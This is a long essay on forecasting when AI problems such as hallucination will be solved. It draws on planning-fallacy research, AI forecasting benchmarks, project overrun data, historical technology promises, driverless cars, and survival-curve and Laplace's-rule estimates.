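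This example shows only that the two errors are compatible. Wagenaar and Sagaria studied growing quantities, and people may think differently about shrinking ones. But the engineer could avoid both errors by thinking in percentage changes, as Todd recommends for AI trends.

### Trick questions, smaller overruns and motives

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that researchers had exaggerated overconfidence by choosing misleading questions. In 1991 he and two colleagues picked cities at random from all the large ones in West Germany and asked Germans which of two had more inhabitants. People's confidence matched their accuracy almost exactly. Overconfidence also disappeared when people estimated how many of their last 50 answers were right, instead of rating their confidence in each one.

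The objection works well for questions with two possible answers, but not for ranges. Klayman and colleagues also picked questions at random, and still found that people's ranges were much too narrow. The objection is also hard to apply to the thesis study, because the researchers chose a type of project rather than individual projects they knew would run late.

Gigerenzer's point about frequencies fits the planning experiments well. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they had finished about 68% of their past projects later than expected, so about 32% were on time. In the experiments, between 29% and 44% of students finished by the time they had predicted when they had no help applying their past experience. So students were fairly accurate about how often they were late, but far too confident about each new project. Asking an AI company how many of its last ten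 research deadlines it met might be more informative than asking how sure it is of meeting the next one.

Delays may be smaller than the famous disasters suggest. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2006) challenged a widely quoted claim that software projects cost nearly three times as much as planned, and found average overruns of about a third in other surveys. If solving hallucination were estimated to take five years and took a third longer, it would take just under seven. But these averages mostly describe ordinary, completed projects, whereas a research problem may need a method that nobody has found.

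An early date may also be deliberate. This is called strategic optimism when the speaker gains from the early date, as the chief executive of an AI company may. Buehler and colleagues note that people who want a government to pay for a project may give low estimates to win approval. *The Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, 2008) describes evidence that rewards for finishing quickly make time estimates worse and rewards for accuracy make them better.

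But strategic optimism can't be the whole explanation. Kahneman and Tversky point out that people often underestimate even when they face a penalty for it, and the students had no one to persuade. A listener usually can't tell whether an executive is mistaken or exaggerating, but the remedies differ. Training in forecasting may help someone who is mistaken, while someone who is exaggerating needs a reason to stop, such as a bet.

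### What improves estimates

Feedback can make people well calibrated if they get it quickly and often. Weather forecasters who gave ranges for the next day's temperature were right almost exactly as often as they said they would be. Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to forecasters seeing similar conditions many times and learning how often each outcome follows. Someone predicting when language models will stop hallucinating doesn't get this repeated feedback. Feedback also doesn't always work. Buehler and colleagues cite experiments in which people kept planning more errands than they could finish, even after repeatedly running out of time.

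Just telling people to give wider ranges has little effect. To correct the usual bias in 98% ranges, people would have to raise the chance of a surprise (a true value outside the range) from 2%, which they can ignore, to around 30%, which they should plan for.

The best evidence on training and teamwork comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training, which covered the use of base rates, improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner (2015), in *Superforecasting*, report that forecasters working in teams were 23% more accurate than those working alone. These gains are useful but modest, since a 10% improvement would lower a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18.

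Combining forecasts also helps, depending on whose forecasts they are. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus tournament in which the combined forecast of the ten best AI systems nearly matched that of a team of professionals. The combined forecast of all 274 systems was far worse.

Forecasts are less accurate for more distant events. According to an article in Hindustan Times, a 2015 study led by Barbara Mellers found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days away. In Tetlock's earlier research on political and economic experts, accuracy fell toward chance at around five years. The claim about hallucination has about the same horizon, though technical trends may be steadier than politics.

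Kahneman and Tversky's remedy is to combine an expert's estimate with past cases. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books sell 4,000 on average. The publisher can tell which of two books will sell more 80% of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, a rough measure of how predictable sales are. The publisher should therefore move only 60% of the way from the average to the original estimate, which gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

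The same calculation can change a predicted date a lot. Suppose an engineer expects to fix a problem in five years, similar problems took fifteen on average, and the engineer correctly predicts which of two problems will be solved first only 60% of the time. The predictability is then 0.2, and the corrected estimate is 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 13 years.

Expertise narrows the range less than one might expect. If an expert's predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with outcomes, the expert's range should be only 8% narrower than the range for all similar cases, because √(1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.92.

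This method needs past cases, and some forecasts have few or none. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of predicting when leukemia will be cured, and predicting when AI models will stop hallucinating is hard for the same reason. Kahneman and Tversky suggest changing the question so that more cases become comparable, for example by asking by what percentage projects overran. They also say that nobody had systematically tested their procedure.

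There is now some indirect evidence from AI forecasters that using base rates improves forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a survey of people who build these systems. Of the 15 most successful builders, 40% said their systems calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half. The more successful builders may have had other advantages too, so the survey doesn't show how much the base rates helped.

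### AI forecasters

AI systems now match superforecasters on short-term questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test, uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores as 68.8 for the best AI systems, 68.9 for a typical superforecaster and 62.8 for an ordinary person. Answering 50% every time would score 50, and a perfect forecaster would score 100.

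Other competitions have had similar results. In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. In the separate tournament that Wilson describes, the professionals' lead over the best AI systems shrank from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 in the summer of 2026, which is far too small to be statistically significant.

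The institute's researchers had predicted this fairly well. According to Sarma and colleagues, the researchers extended the trend in ForecastBench scores and projected parity for late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Parity came a few months early but well inside that interval, which was more than two years wide.

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its adjustment for the different questions becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

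Some AI systems may also rely on other people's forecasts. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that no entrant, AI or human, had reliably beaten the current market price supplied with some ForecastBench questions. A system that mostly copies the market would be much less useful for a safety problem with no betting market.

Nobody has yet tested these systems properly on questions that take years to resolve. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that mostly the shortest ones have resolved so far. Testing on past events is difficult because a model may already know what happened, and telling it to ignore that doesn't work well. A fair test of five-year forecasts would require either waiting five years or using a model trained only on text that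 is at least five years old.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two AI systems for the chance that the rate of common colds in the US would halve by 2040. Their forecasts were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three may have relied on the same evidence and made the same mistake, and nobody can score the forecasts for years.

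AI progress seems especially hard for AI forecasters to predict. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that leading human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one within months. An AI forecaster may therefore share human forecasters' bias on questions about AI, even if it matches them on everything else.

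## Deadlines in engineering, medicine and technology

The students in the planning experiments worked on tasks that took days or weeks. Fixing a safety problem across an industry is more like a large engineering project, and researchers have collected records of thousands of such projects.

Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford specialist in large projects, has data on more than 16,000 of them, from nuclear power stations to Olympic Games. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a strategy+business review of his 2023 book with Dan Gardner, reports that 91.5% went over budget, over schedule or both.

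His colleague Alexander Budzier has newer data on more than 22,000 projects, probably including many of the same ones. According to the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026), half met their budget, 8% met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. So only about one in six of the projects that met their budget also finished on time. Budzier runs a firm that advises on large projects, which gives him a commercial interest in alarming figures. The figures also don't show how late the delayed projects were.

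Budzier says the biggest warning sign of a serious overrun is people on the project calling it unique, because they then stop learning from earlier projects. An unsolved research problem is more plausibly unique than a bridge, but a research team can still lose its staff or budget, as OpenAI's superalignment team did.

### The long tail of IT projects

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014, and compares actual with estimated costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost about what its planners had estimated, and overruns were about as common as underruns. But on average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates. In the most extreme case, a small job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

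A minority of projects with very large overruns explains the gap between the median and the average. According to figures in strategy+business, 18% of IT projects overrun by more than 50%, and those projects overrun by 447% on average. They add 0.18 × 447% ≈ 80 percentage points to the average across all projects, which matches the entire average overrun.

The large overruns follow a power law, a pattern in which extreme cases are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the share that cost at least 2*k* times their estimate is about *k*^−1.3. So about 41% of the projects that reach double their estimate go on to reach four times, and about 41% of those reach eight times, which means the risk of another doubling doesn't fall as the overrun grows.

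Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail comes from dependencies between the parts of a system, because a fault in one part can force a chain of changes in others. They produced a similar pattern in a computer simulation. They also found power laws in schedule overruns, for the smaller set of projects with schedule data.

If fixing hallucination followed the same pattern as IT costs, a five-year estimate would be about right as a median, but the average would be nine years. The true average could be higher. Only 29 of the 367 firms the team approached agreed to share their records, and firms that track their projects carefully probably run them better. The data also exclude cancelled projects, and a research problem may never be solved.

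Extreme overruns also occur outside software. *Big is Fragile* (2016) examined 245 large dams and found that three-quarters went over budget. The median overrun was 27% and the mean was 96%, and one dam in ten cost more than three times its estimate.

### Reference class forecasting

Planners can use such records to correct a new estimate. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes reference class forecasting, a three-step method for taking the outside view. The planner chooses a class of similar finished projects, works out how far each exceeded its estimate, and places the new project within that range of outcomes. The UK's transport department and Treasury adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

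Suppose engineers estimate that a railway will cost £1 billion. If investors will accept a 50% chance of an overrun, *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives a correction of 40% for rail projects, which raises the budget to £1.4 billion. If they will accept only a 10% chance, *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* gives a correction of 68%, which raises it to £1.68 billion. The planner doesn't have to predict what will go wrong. The same method works for dates. If half of all comparable projects took at least 40% longer than planned, a five-year plan should become a seven-year one.

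*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) points out that the method assumes a new project will go no better or worse than past ones. Planners can adjust the forecast if the project really is different. But nearly every team can think of a reason why it will do better than average, and the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that adjusting without objective evidence can bring the optimism back.

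A budget corrected by reference class forecasting can still be too low. In 2004 consultants used the method to estimate that Edinburgh's planned tram line had an 80% chance of costing no more than about £400 million. The city built a shorter line than planned, which opened three years late and cost £776 million, or roughly £630 million in 2004 prices. One overrun doesn't discredit the method, because a budget with an 80% chance of being met should be exceeded one time in five.

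The method's effect is hard to measure because adding 40% to every budget will shrink overruns even if the projects cost as much as before. A fair test would compare final costs with both the original and the corrected estimates, and check whether about one in five projects exceeded budgets set to have an 80% chance of being enough.

### The dispute over Flyvbjerg's data

Other researchers dispute the data behind these corrections. In *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argue that the evidence for blaming cost overruns on the planning fallacy comes from flawed methods and does not stand up to scrutiny.

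Part of the dispute is about which estimate researchers should use as the baseline when they measure an overrun. Suppose a government announces a railway at £100 million, approves a larger design two years later at £150 million, and finally pays £165 million. The overrun is 65% from the announcement but only 10% from the approval. The 65% includes the cost of choosing a larger design, which isn't a forecasting error. But researchers who measure from the approval ignore the possibility that the low £100 million estimate won support for the railway.

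In *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and Budzier (2018) had already replied to an earlier critique by two of the same researchers. Flyvbjerg and his coauthors insist on using one consistent baseline and all valid data, and they object to samples that leave out extreme cases. Because overruns have a long tail, removing a few disasters could make the average overrun almost disappear.

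AI predictions have the same baseline problem. A company that moves its target date back every year will look punctual against its last date and very late against its first. Anyone scoring an executive's claim about when hallucination will be solved should use the date people believed at the time.

### Checking old technology forecasts

Most building projects use methods that have worked before, so a claim that researchers will solve an open problem is more like a forecast of new technology than a construction schedule. Several teams have checked old technology forecasts.

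Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine features of a forecast, such as its method and subject, affected its accuracy. They counted a forecast as successful if it missed the event's actual date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A ten-year forecast made in 1990 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. For a five-year forecast the margin is eighteen months, so an event that happens two years early counts as a miss.

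*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that Fye and colleagues found success rates of about 38% to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead, but only 14% for longer ones. The misses were as likely to be too early as too late. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while methods based on numerical data were best at predicting when. An AI researcher could therefore be right that hallucination is solvable but predict the date poorly.

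The same group later enlarged the study. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. About 8% were too vague or incomplete to assess, and the analysts could verify 1,055 of the rest. Shorter-term forecasts and those based on numerical trends again did better.

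*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same 30% rule to forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects including population and the economy as well as technology. The table shows the success rates for the five methods with more than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 80 | 48% |
| Describing a trend in words | 37 | 41% |
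| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

Mullins estimates that random guesses would have succeeded 21% of the time, which is not significantly different from the experts' 16%. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study by the research organization RAND, so the result is weak evidence about experts in general. Only 19 of the predicted events had a known date, and on average they happened about six years earlier than the experts had said. That average makes the experts look too pessimistic because it excludes predicted events that haven't happened yet.

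Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found that accuracy hardly changed with how far ahead a forecast looked. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. The choice of documents may explain part of the difference. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Mullins's study, had picked them partly for their analytical rigor.

This choice also helps explain why only eight of the 769 forecasts in the study, about 1%, were too vague to score. The researchers left 43% of the rest unverified because they ran out of time or couldn't find reliable information.

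Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives examples of vague forecasts. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't define "reliable." Open Philanthropy also found that most old forecasts didn't state a probability, and that the five-year decline in accuracy in Philip Tetlock's data was smaller than the usual summary suggests.

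### Why one study found 76% accuracy

Kott and Perconti's own results were far more encouraging. They took 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five works published in the 1990s and 2000, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to rate each from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average rating was 0.76.

The test was much easier to pass than the 30% rule. A technology counted if any advanced country had a working, tested prototype by 2020, no matter how early it had arrived or whether anyone used it in the field. Kott and Perconti also excluded vague predictions at the start and did not count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee. By a similar standard, hallucination would count as solved once one laboratory had a reliable model.

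Predictions about sensors, communications and computing averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65. An older review found a similar split. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. But about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, according to Kott and Perconti. One suggested explanation is that steady trends in cost and performance made computing easier to forecast.

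Accuracy varied even more by subject in a 1976 review by George Wise, which O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* summarizes. The share of correct forecasts ranged from 18% for housing technology to 78% for new materials, with a median of 45% across 18 fields. A forecaster who knew only that a claim was about technology could therefore justify a starting probability from about 15% to 75%, depending on the field and the scoring rule. For a claim with a fairly precise date, the studies that used the 30% rule are more relevant, and they suggest a starting probability below 50%.

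### Five dated promises

These percentages don't explain why some dates were right, but five famous cases give some clues. In each, a leader, official, scientist or executive publicly named a problem and a date for solving it, and that date has passed. Successes and failures both qualify, but famous cases can't provide a success rate.

| Promise | Result | Was the science known when the date was set? |
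|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy, 1961: a person on the Moon and safely back by the end of the decade | Met in July 1969 | Mostly: the physics was known, but much of the engineering was not |
| Margaret Heckler, US health secretary, April 1984: an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years | First US trial in 1987, but still no approved vaccine | No: researchers had only just identified the virus |
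| Bill Gates, January 2004: spam solved in two years | Missed | Partly: filters existed, but spammers could get around them |
| Anthony Fauci, US infectious disease official, March 2020: a Covid-19 vaccine in a year to eighteen months | Met early, in December 2020 | Mostly: work on related viruses had identified a target |
| Homi Bhabha, Indian physicist, 1955: a way to control fusion energy within twenty years | Missed | Partly: the reaction was known, but not how to contain it |

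Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing by the end of the decade less than three weeks after the first American spaceflight, which lasted fifteen minutes. But the project needed no new physics, and anyone could see whether it had succeeded. At its peak, NASA received more than 4% of the federal budget. Apollo survived a 1967 fire that killed three astronauts, which might have ended a program with less political support.

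The two vaccines show how much the underlying science matters. Most people recover from Covid-19, so researchers knew that the immune system could defeat the virus. Almost nobody clears HIV without treatment, and the virus mutates so fast that it keeps escaping the body's defenses. Decades of well-funded research have not overcome this. Heckler promised only that a vaccine would be ready for testing, not that it would work, and she was about a year too optimistic. A company could likewise start testing a promising fix for hallucination on time and still be decades from a solution.

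The US government's Covid-19 vaccine program also fell far short of its goal of delivering 300 million doses by January 2021, because mass-producing a vaccine is a different problem from finding one.

Gates predicted that spam would be solved within two years. Spam still makes up nearly half of all email, but filters now keep most of it out of people's inboxes. For ordinary users the problem is largely solved, though that took longer than two years. It isn't solved in any stricter sense, because spammers change their messages when filters improve. This adaptation makes spam a closer parallel to prompt injection than to hallucination.

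Fusion had no such opponent and was still late. In December 2022, 47 years after Bhabha's deadline, a US laboratory produced more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the fuel. The lasers drew roughly a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the reaction released, and no fusion power station exists yet. Supporters of fusion blame governments for never funding the faster programs that planners proposed in the 1970s. They may be right, but a forecast of when fusion power will arrive has to account for funding as well as physics.

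### Driverless cars

Of these examples, driverless cars are the most similar to an AI safety problem. Their software learns from data, early versions worked most of the time, and executives with products to sell predicted when the remaining failures would end.

In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and none got further than about seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours. The course had no pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming traffic, so this rapid progress was weak evidence that driverless cars would be on ordinary roads within a few years.

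Companies and their leaders then gave confident dates for driverless cars. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people could use them within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride services by 2021, but gave up on the project in 2022. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in December 2015 that its cars would have complete autonomy in about two years. In 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's first robotaxi service opened in June 2025, in one city, with an employee in every car.

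Waymo, which began as Google's driverless car project, came closest to meeting the early dates. It opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. On a generous reading, driverless cars did arrive by about 2020, though most people who heard the predictions would have expected them to be more widely available.

By November 2026, six years later, Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If "solved" means safer than a typical person, Waymo appears to have solved driving on the roads it serves, about two decades after the desert race.

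That same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one with no fix yet, according to Carscoops. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still make mistakes that almost no human driver would.

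### Why rare situations take years

Suppose a driverless car fails in ten common situations, each met once every 1,000 miles, and in 1,000 rare ones, each met once every ten million miles. At first it fails about once every 100 miles. When engineers fix the ten common problems, it fails only once every 10,000 miles, a roughly hundredfold improvement. For another hundredfold improvement, they have to fix 990 of the rare problems. If their test cars drive a million miles a year, they will meet each rare problem about once a decade.

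A sensible rule can also be dangerous in rare situations. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her too and then pulled over, which is usually the right thing to do after a collision. But she was underneath, and it dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year.

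Even confirming that rare failures are gone takes a long time. Road crashes in the US kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles of driving. To be 95% confident that its cars do no worse, a company would need them to drive about 250 million miles without a death, because a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of doing that. Waymo's cars had driven only slightly more than that distance by June 2026.

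Hallucination should be easier to work on in this respect, because a developer can ask a model a million questions in a day without endangering anyone, though someone still has to check the answers. But Waymo can limit its cars to cities it has mapped and tested, while people ask chatbots about everything. The equivalent for a chatbot is to abstain from questions outside its knowledge, and it has to identify those questions itself.

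### What went with meeting a date

The table compares the six cases on four features that might explain why some dates held.

| Case | Known principles | One clear test | Sustained money | No opponent who adapts | Date met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covid-19 vaccine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| HIV vaccine | No | Yes | Yes | No | Ready for testing a year late, no vaccine yet |
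| Spam | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fusion power | Partly | Partly | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Driverless cars | Partly | No | At Waymo, but not at Ford or Cruise | Yes | Mostly no |

Only the two successes had all four features, or nearly all. The coronavirus did adapt, but the variants that partly evaded the vaccines spread after the deadline. Six famous cases are too few to show which feature matters most, and principles are easier to call "known" after a project has succeeded. Money alone was clearly not enough to produce an HIV vaccine, nor was the lack of an opponent enough to achieve fusion.

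By these standards, hallucination most resembles driverless cars. Developers have plenty of money but only some of the principles they need, and few users are trying to make the model fail. The field lacks a single clear test, which is the easiest of the four features to supply because companies could agree on one long before anyone knows how to pass it.

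## Working out the odds from how long problems last

Forecasters can use records of past projects to correct a planner's predicted date, but they need a date to start from. When nobody has a credible one, they can estimate a probability from how long similar problems have stayed open.

### Survival curves and hazard rates

A survival curve shows what share of a set of problems is still open a given number of years after someone posed them. It starts at 100% and drops each time someone solves one. The half-life is the time the curve takes to fall to 50%.

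The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a still-open problem gets solved. Suppose researchers solve 20 of 100 problems in the first year and 16 of the remaining 80 in the second. They solve fewer problems in the second year, but the hazard rate is 20% in both. If they solved only 8 of the 80, the rate would halve to 10%, perhaps because the easy problems had already been solved.

Open problems make the curve harder to draw, because nobody knows how long they will last. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It counts each open problem only up to its present age. For example, if researchers solved one of ten problems when it was three years old, the curve drops to 90% at that age. Three others are only five years old today, so they leave the count at five years. If researchers solved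 one of the remaining six at ten years, the curve drops by a sixth, to 75%. Averaging the two solved problems would give six and a half years and ignore the eight that are still open.

### What mathematical conjectures suggest

AI safety has no dataset of this kind, but mathematics does. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, updated the list in 2020 and drew a Kaplan–Meier curve (Bergal 2020, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*). An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely.

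An exponential curve means that the hazard rate is constant, here about 0.6% a year. So the chance that someone solves a given open conjecture within the next five years is 1 − 2^(−5/117), or about 3%, whether it has been open for ten years or two hundred.

Bergal's write-up doesn't state how many conjectures the curve covers. In a similar study, *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) found usable dates for 144 conjectures on Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had settled 60. A constant 1% chance of being settled each year fitted the data reasonably well. That implies a half-life of 69 years and about a 5% chance of being settled within five years. Other curves fitted about as well, and Hisano and Sornette said they couldn't draw a firm conclusion because they had too little data and the world had changed too much over the period it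 covered.

Both datasets contain only conjectures that people remember. As Bergal notes, hard problems may be more famous, which would make the estimated half-life too long. But people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would have the opposite effect. Hisano and Sornette found signs that many conjectures solved within a few years or decades were missing, so the true half-life for all conjectures is probably shorter than either estimate.

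These datasets have produced at least one bad forecast. In 2010 two writers in New Scientist used 18 solved problems to estimate a 50% chance that by 2024 someone would settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Readers objected that the writers had left out unsolved problems. Hisano and Sornette included them and got 41%, but P versus NP is still open.

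Their 41% also looks too high for their own model. At 1% a year, the chance of a solution in the twelve years from 2012 to 2024 is 11%. The same rate gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was posed, so the calculation seems to include 41 years that had already passed without a solution. Hisano and Sornette say they also allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but to explain the gap, that growth would have to have been far faster than it was.

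Bergal suggests using these conjectures only to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI resemble mathematical ones. Making hallucination rare mostly means lowering a measured error rate, which developers can do gradually, whereas a conjecture stays completely open until someone proves or disproves it. The 3% figure is therefore a better guide to theoretical questions in AI safety than to hallucination.

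### Laplace's rule

For a problem with no suitable dataset, forecasters often use a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It needs only the number of years the problem has stayed open.

The rule assumes that the problem has some fixed chance *p* of being solved each year, and that before any evidence comes in, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of *n* years without a solution is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of *p*, this is 1/(*n* + 1). Similarly, the chance of *n* + *m* years without a solution is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that a problem already open for *n* years will stay open for *m* more, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of a solution in those *m* years is therefore:

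*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Under this rule the estimated chance of a solution falls as the years pass, even though *p* never changes, because each year without a solution is evidence that *p* is low.

The answer depends heavily on the start date. Hallucination has been a public problem for four years counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, or eight counting from 2018, when researchers already used the word for errors in machine translation. Adversarial examples have been an open problem for thirteen years.

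| Years already open | Chance within five years, counting in years | Counting in months | Counting in years, with a 10% chance in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 55% | 28% |
| 8 | 36% | 38% | 23% |
| 13 | 26% | 28% | 19% |

The unit of time matters less here, but it can matter a lot when the record is short. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, give the example of two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 33%. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48%. They disagree because each has assumed a 50% chance of an earthquake in the first trial, which is a decade long for one and a year long for the other.

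Sevilla and Erdil solve this by dividing time into ever smaller units, which simplifies the formula to *m*/(*n* + *m*). For a problem open for eight years, this gives a 5/13, or 38%, chance of a solution in the next five. The rule no longer depends on the unit, but they warn that it still does badly when a problem has been open only briefly and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

The rule is only a starting point, because it gives any new problem an 83% chance of being solved within five years, whether the task is fixing a software bug or curing aging. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, because it gives them a 50% chance in the first time step (here, a year). It recommends basing a lower figure on similar cases or common sense. If the first-year chance is 10%, the formula becomes *m*/(*n*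 + *m* + 9), which produces the last column of the table. This lowers the five-year estimate for a four-year-old problem from 50% to 28% and makes the start date matter less.

*An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs* (Sempere, 2023) lists 206 open mathematical conjectures and uses Laplace's rule to predict how many will be solved. Its 90% intervals are 6 to 16 within three years, 11 to 24 within five and 23 to 40 within ten. At Bergal's rate, mathematicians would solve only about six in five years, and at Hisano and Sornette's about ten. The five-year count, due in early 2028, could have shown which method works better, but AI has since begun solving such problems, so a high count might only reflect that change.

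### Adding a chance of "never"

Laplace's rule and an exponential survival curve both assume that someone will eventually solve the problem, since the probability they give approaches 100% over a long enough period. That assumption is poor if "solved" means that a model never hallucinates, because developers may never achieve that.

A forecaster can set aside some probability that a problem will never be solved and apply a half-life to the rest. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the problem will never be solved, and that otherwise it has a half-life of five years. The chance of a solution within five years is then 70% × 50% = 35%.

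The forecaster started with a 30% chance that the problem would never be solved and a 35% chance that it would be solved, but only after more than five years. If those five years pass without a solution, the probability of "never" rises to 30/(30 + 35), or about 46%.

| Years without a solution | Chance of "never" | Chance of a solution in the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 35% |
| 5 | 46% | 27% |
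| 10 | 63% | 18% |
| 15 | 77% | 11% |

So a forecaster who today gives a problem a 35% chance of being solved within five years should give it a lower chance in 2031 if it is still open and nothing else has changed. People who keep predicting a fix in the same number of years are ignoring the evidence from each failure to solve the problem. They could reasonably stay as optimistic only if they had also seen progress, such as a steep fall in error rates.

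The 30% chance of "never" is a judgment, and it should depend on what "solved" means. If it means a chatbot that makes no errors, a forecaster might put "never" at 60%, which gives a five-year chance of 20%. If it means a chatbot whose errors are rare enough for ordinary use, "never" might be 5%, and the five-year chance is about 48%. The five-year half-life is also only an illustration, and a longer one would lower all the five-year chances.

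Laplace's rule can also be modified to allow for a problem never being solved. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, 2023) discusses how the biologist changed the rule to give some probability to a pattern that never breaks. Starting with a 50% chance of "never" and using Laplace's rule for the other 50% gives the same formula. After eight years without a solution, the chance of "never" is 90%, and the chance of a solution within the next five years is 3.6%, a tenth of Laplace's 36%.

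This is far too pessimistic for most safety problems. The rule still assumes that a solvable problem will probably be solved in its first year or two, so eight years of failure count as strong evidence that the problem is impossible. Many problems took more than eight years to solve.

### How AI has changed the hazard in mathematics

All these calculations assume that the future will be like the past. For the conjectures, this means assuming a constant hazard rate, but the events of 2025 and 2026 are strong evidence that the rate is not constant.

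The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand open problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023. From January 2024 to August 2025, he changed 111 from "open" to "solved," though some had been solved years earlier. By August 2026, the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

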